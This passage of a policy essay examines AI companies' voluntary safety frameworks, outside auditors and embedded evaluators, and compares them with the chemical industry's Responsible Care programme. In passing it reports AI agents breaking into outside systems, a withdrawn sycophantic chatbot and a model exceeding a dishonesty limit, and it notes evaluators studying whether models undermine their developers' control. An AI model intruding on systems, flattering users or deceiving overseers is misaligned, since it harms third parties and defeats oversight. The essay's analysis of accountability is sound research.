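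These dates make the promises much easier to check, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract. The auditors are also due a month before the standards. They could use that month to help improve the standards, or they could have little to audit against. In either case, the company writes the standards. Gallagher raised this problem before the Accord existed, predicting that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its thin framework because the company had designed it to be easy to pass.

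In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) sees a loophole in the auditing provision and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but the concern is sound. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one unless somebody else decides who is qualified.

### Evaluators inside the companies

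In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and on 15 October it announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

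METR publishes its own results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but METR has greater access and broader rights to publish.

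Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's promise on 12 September by pledging employee-level access at OpenAI too. Two months later, OpenAI announced a narrower arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), which will each work within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

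Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or over their successors. They will look at training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

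Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters when a company controls what evaluators can see, because readers could otherwise mistake a clean result from a narrow investigation for a general endorsement.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers say the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which it may well do, and did not mention the pledge. The Accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could report that it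 had kept that promise before it had met Altman's stronger pledge.

METR's work at Anthropic has already shown why inside access is valuable. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

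METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has other conditions, so this figure alone does not show that the company had crossed it. Anthropic's public statement of "less than two" was literally consistent with the private estimate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders now know how close the estimate was to two, but Anthropic's redactions prevent them from checking it.

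## Why some acknowledged risks led to action and others did not

Developers acknowledged all five risks but acted on some much more than others. This table shows where each risk falls on the five steps and names companies where they differ.

| Risk | 1. Named | 2. Tested | 3. Threshold with a consequence | 4. Action at some cost | 5. Promise kept on revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: filters from 2025, then most biology blocked on Fable 5 | Partly: Anthropic kept existing safeguards but rewrote its threshold for novel weapons |
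| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | OpenAI yes, Anthropic no | Yes: Mythos Preview withheld, Astra delayed | Too early to tell: OpenAI is preparing a revision |
| AI research automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little: extra reports and a cautious internal trial | No at Anthropic, which removed its lower threshold |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Yes | Weakly | OpenAI until April 2025; later xAI (dishonesty) and Anthropic (sabotage) | Only after failures | No at OpenAI, which moved most of the category to further study |
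| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | OpenAI until April 2025, Google since September 2025 | None known | OpenAI dropped it, Google kept it |

The rows are similar for the first two steps and differ from the third onward. A threshold is neither sufficient nor necessary for action. Anthropic's policy once listed cyber operations under "active assessment". Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the February 2026 version removed even that mention without explanation. Six weeks later, Anthropic still withheld a model because of its hacking ability.

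### Testing the usual explanations

Anthropic cited competition when it withdrew its promise to pause. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan telling Time magazine that the company could not bind itself while rivals were "blazing ahead". She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing providers who fund billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate rules that cut into returns. Yet Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public for two months, and OpenAI released a model with similar hacking skills. Competition also has trouble explaining why companies adopted filters for biology but nothing for persuasion, since the same companies compete just as hard whichever risk is at issue. It may still explain why promises are weak in general.

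Safeguards burden developers more for some risks than for others. A filter on dangerous biology removes a small part of what most customers pay for, and the company can keep training better models. A real limit on automated research would take away something developers badly want, and nothing in Anthropic's planned response to crossing the threshold for that risk slows research down. Anthropic likewise kept the security protections it had already built but no longer promises much more expensive defences against theft by governments. Persuasion is the exception, because OpenAI dropped the category even though keeping it would have required little more than some tests for each model. Its models had scored well below the level that would have blocked a release.

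Difficulty of measurement does not seem to fully explain why developers acted on some risks and not others. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy, a model's ability to work alone for long periods, but developers also could not directly test whether a model helps people build a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI had different rules for uncertainty. Anthropic's policy at the time required evidence that a model was safely below the threshold, so it switched on its biological safeguards when its tests could not settle the question. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. Developers also had filters ready for biology. For loss of control, Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described open research directions, so they had few safeguards to switch on.

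Precise wording makes it easier for outsiders to prove a breach, but it seems to have had less influence on whether companies acted. Vague wording helped OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. However, xAI set a clear numerical limit on lying and still released a model that exceeded it. The biological threshold that led to action in 2025 was much vaguer, since it depended on whether a model could "significantly" help someone.

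Companies also judge their own models. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 shows the danger of this, because the company followed up only with staff who had given worrying answers. Holden Karnofsky described heavy pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, though Gallagher notes that he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. However, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" when it could have argued for a lower rating. This may be partly because government institutes and security firms can test hacking skills for themselves and would have noticed if the rating was too low. Only people inside a company can see how much AI is speeding up its research, so self-judgement is probably least reliable on that question.

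Outside pressure explains several of the fastest responses. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it added tests for sycophancy after it had to withdraw a flattering version of ChatGPT. A government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5. Customers want secure products, but they also want fewer refusals, and Anthropic soon narrowed the biology filters that had frustrated them. Incidents can also widen the debate, as when Helen Toner of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, used the Hugging Face attack to argue that oversight must cover systems companies use internally. But no comparable incident or law explains why Anthropic activated its biological safeguards in May 2025, and Anthropic did not pause when its own models later broke into outside systems.

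A combination of these explanations fits the table better than any one of them. Developers mostly acted when they had a safeguard that let them keep improving their models, and when omitting it would have broken a written rule or repeated a recent embarrassment. Biology met both conditions in 2025, and so did hacking in the summer of 2026. Research automation does not meet the first, because the obvious safeguard is to slow the research. For persuasion, filters and usage rules were available, but no model came near OpenAI's threshold and no scandal pushed developers to act. Mythos Preview does not fit this pattern well, because Anthropic had neither a rule nor an incident to explain its restraint, though it may have held back because it believed its own warning.

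Five risks and a few companies are too small a sample to prove any of this. The cases are not independent either, since the companies watch and copy one another.

### What costless statements can convey

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send and do not bind the sender. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the original model, in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver who then makes a decision affecting both. In this model, when the two want somewhat different things, the sender gives only a rough category, even if it knows the exact answer.

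Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability to show when an employer can believe what an applicant says. If able applicants would enjoy a demanding job and less able ones would hate it, neither has a reason to lie, so the employer can believe them. But if the job also pays so well that everyone wants it, every applicant will claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

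Most real cases fall in between. Suppose, for example, that a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The public will be as cautious as it thinks the danger warrants. The company wants the public's estimate of the danger to be lower than the true value by an amount *b*, and it dislikes estimates above and below that target equally.

If the company reported exact figures, the public would expect it to understate them. It can still credibly report "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.5 + 2*b*, where *b* is how far below the true figure it wants the public's estimate to be. If *b* is 0.1, the line is at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The public then takes "low" to mean 0.35 and "high" to mean 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company whose true figure is 0.7 wants the public to believe 0.6, which is halfway between those midpoints,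 so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. Companies below the line prefer "low" and those above it prefer "high", so both tell the truth. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the line reaches the top of the scale and the company's words carry no information.

In this example, "low" covers more than twice as wide a range as "high", so an admission of danger is more informative than a reassurance. It is reasonable to read the companies' documents the same way. A "low" risk rating is consistent with a wide range of risk levels, whereas OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra was definite and unwelcome.

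The conclusion depends on the company wanting to look safe, but an AI developer may also gain from looking dangerous, because a dangerous model is usually a powerful one. Fudan University notes that outside observers linked Anthropic's call for an industry-wide slowdown to its preparations to sell shares. If those observers are right, some of the warnings deserve less weight too. The Astra statement is more credible than most because OpenAI's own framework attached duties to it.

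If acknowledgments are cheap talk, they should be poor predictors of what a company will do next. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 fits this view well, because its signatories went on to behave very differently from one another. Dario Amodei's Senate testimony about biological weapons fits it less well, since Anthropic later built safeguards against the danger he described. People outside a company can also rely on its cheap talk, and so can its employees. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power helped it keep researchers who never received most of that computing power. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less and trust more than game theory says they should. In their account, people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it.

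Companies can make their statements more credible by attaching a cost to them. In a study of *costly signals*, CSET distinguishes four ways of doing this:

- A sender can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- It can sink costs at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- It can accept costs that continue into the future, such as regular verification.
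- It can pay up front for something that may later repay part of the expense, such as models that are easier to interpret.

Published thresholds belong to the first group, so a company is held to them only by the embarrassment of abandoning them. Anthropic showed that a company can bear that embarrassment when it withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra belongs to the third group, since it uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the framework's promise to halt, because the company has to keep supplying that computing power.

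### When policy and practice come apart

Sociologists have a different explanation for promises that change little. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, introduced *decoupling*, in which an organisation adopts a formal policy but keeps its everyday practice separate. They argue that organisations win support by having the rules and departments that society expects, whether or not these help with the work. Sometimes following the rules strictly would hinder the work, but openly rejecting them would lose support. Organisations therefore keep the rules on paper, leave their goals vague and avoid close inspection. Outsiders often accept the paperwork at face value.

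Applied to AI, the theory suggests that companies would publish similar safety frameworks, behave quite differently from what they wrote, and resist outside checks. Much of this happened. Twelve companies published frameworks that shared many parts, and xAI's first draft covered no model the company was selling or building. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own learning than for holding them to account. Anthropic fits the theory less well. It applied biological safeguards in line with its written policy in May 2025, and it later invited staff from METR, an outside organization, into its offices.

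A gap between policy and practice can be unintentional. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a company respond without central coordination, the gap can be intentional or can emerge without anyone planning it. Anthropic's missing biological filters seem to have been unintended, because a software setting had switched them off unnoticed. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, repeatedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for more computing power, so they must have known that the team was short of it.

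Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupled policies as necessarily fraudulent or useless. Staff who believe in a formal policy may work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed. Karnofsky described something similar at Anthropic, where the promise to pause helped busy departments cooperate on safeguards.

A company can also follow its policy and still not achieve the policy's aim. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, and argue that it is now more common and more important than the older problem of a gap between policy and practice. They expect it where people cannot easily tell whether a policy works. Organisations in that position tend to become more complicated, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their main goals.

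Google followed its framework on persuasion by testing how well Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people, but the threshold did not cover the model's greater willingness to argue for harmful ideas. Anthropic has revised its policy so many times that the process seems endless, although any policy for a technology changing as fast as AI would need frequent revision.

Stricter rules may not close this gap. *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) examines voluntary sustainability standards, such as those for timber and fair-trade coffee. Where results are hard to observe, the people who set standards write concrete, uniform rules so that members cannot merely pretend to comply. But uniform rules fit complicated situations poorly and discourage people from thinking for themselves, so better compliance can mean less progress towards the goal. Anthropic's early testing deadline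 had this problem, since it was easy to check but, by the company's account, led to rushed tests. Wijen's argument is theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect this trade-off but does not measure its size.

Wijen suggests encouraging members to adopt the goal as their own and leaving room for local differences. This is sensible advice for a company committed to the goal, but it does little to constrain one looking for an excuse not to pursue it.

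### Whether early promises had to be provisional

The trade-off between rules and goals supports a common defence of companies that revised their promises. In 2023 nobody knew how to test properly for most of these dangers or which safeguards would work, so early promises had to be provisional. A company that used good judgement might also protect people better than one that strictly followed a badly drafted rule.

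Williams and Freund make a version of this case for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which they disliked at first. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep its promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly, explain why and publish more about its risks. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that it promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable.

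Anthropic's original promise was not absolute, because the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened this exception to cover ordinary rivals with weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have corrected people who believed the promise was binding.

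Critics reply that this defence removes the point of promising in advance. A promise matters when a company has much to lose by stopping and would otherwise continue, and by then even sincere people will find reasons to think the rule was badly written. If the company may replace the rule with its latest judgement, outsiders are relying on that judgement alone, as they would be without a promise.

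Williams and Freund accept part of this. They think a pause would have been a credible warning that could have pushed governments and rivals to act, but doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would do the same. They also say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If well-informed people generally believed that, the promise was less credible than most readers realised.

The defence is convincing for some revisions but not for others. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after trying the shorter one and finding a problem, and provisional promises are meant to allow such changes. But it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, for reasons it could have given months earlier, which looks much more like avoiding a duty. Stelling and colleagues found other frameworks that became weaker without a clear justification. They warn that outsiders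 cannot tell whether a company is learning or retreating from its commitments unless it records and explains its changes.

A company could leave room for judgement and still give its promise some force by announcing changes several months ahead, keeping the old rule for models already in training and letting an outsider approve exceptions. Williams and Freund suggest some less demanding promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. A company can keep these promises without knowing how the technology will develop.

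### What happened in the chemical industry

AI safety frameworks are too new and too few for a statistical test of whether they work. Economists have closely studied a similar effort in the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of voluntary codes, in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry in America fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

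The programme had much in common with AI safety frameworks. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of the programme, reported that it had never expelled one.

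King and Lenox used emissions reports that American law required from larger plants, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. They examined 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on companies joining or leaving, and few did during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made their emissions appear higher. The safest conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign that membership reduced pollution.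 The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Companies that choose to join a self-regulation program may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* tries to remove this problem by using events that affect a company's decision to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, pressure from local regulators on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it should not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method fails if companies pass cleaner technology from one plant to another.

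Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee, a rough proxy for pollution per unit of output. In several versions of the analysis, toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher at members' plants than at comparable ones, which would cancel more than a year of the average 6 percent annual improvement. In 2013 they published a version with a larger sample, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) place it among the studies that found voluntary programmes counterproductive, but note that other researchers are equally convinced that such programmes reduce pollution.

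Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that members' safety improved. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions harm people who live outside the plant. If the same is true of AI, voluntary promises should work better against break-ins that embarrass a developer than against slow harms such as persuasion. The table broadly fits this pattern.

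The chemical industry later required outside certification. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 sites. Since 2017, members' sulphur oxide emissions had fallen by 45 percent. Their hazardous air pollutant emissions had risen by 2 percent, and the number of sites reporting those pollutants had risen by 14 percent. These figures do not compare members with other companies, so they do not show what the audits achieved.

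King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes usually have impartial checks and some outside threat to discipline members. American nuclear power had both. According to King and Lenox, the industry's safety institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also few, and regulation limited competition between them. The leading AI developers are just as few but compete fiercely, and no American regulator can yet shut down an AI model for breaking its developer's safety framework.

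The chemical studies were possible because plants inside and outside the programme reported the same types of emissions to the government in the same way. AI developers have no equivalent reporting system. They choose their own tests, change them as models improve and keep much of the evidence private. Researchers therefore lack the comparable figures they would need to tell whether a safety framework makes a catastrophe considerably less likely or has no effect.
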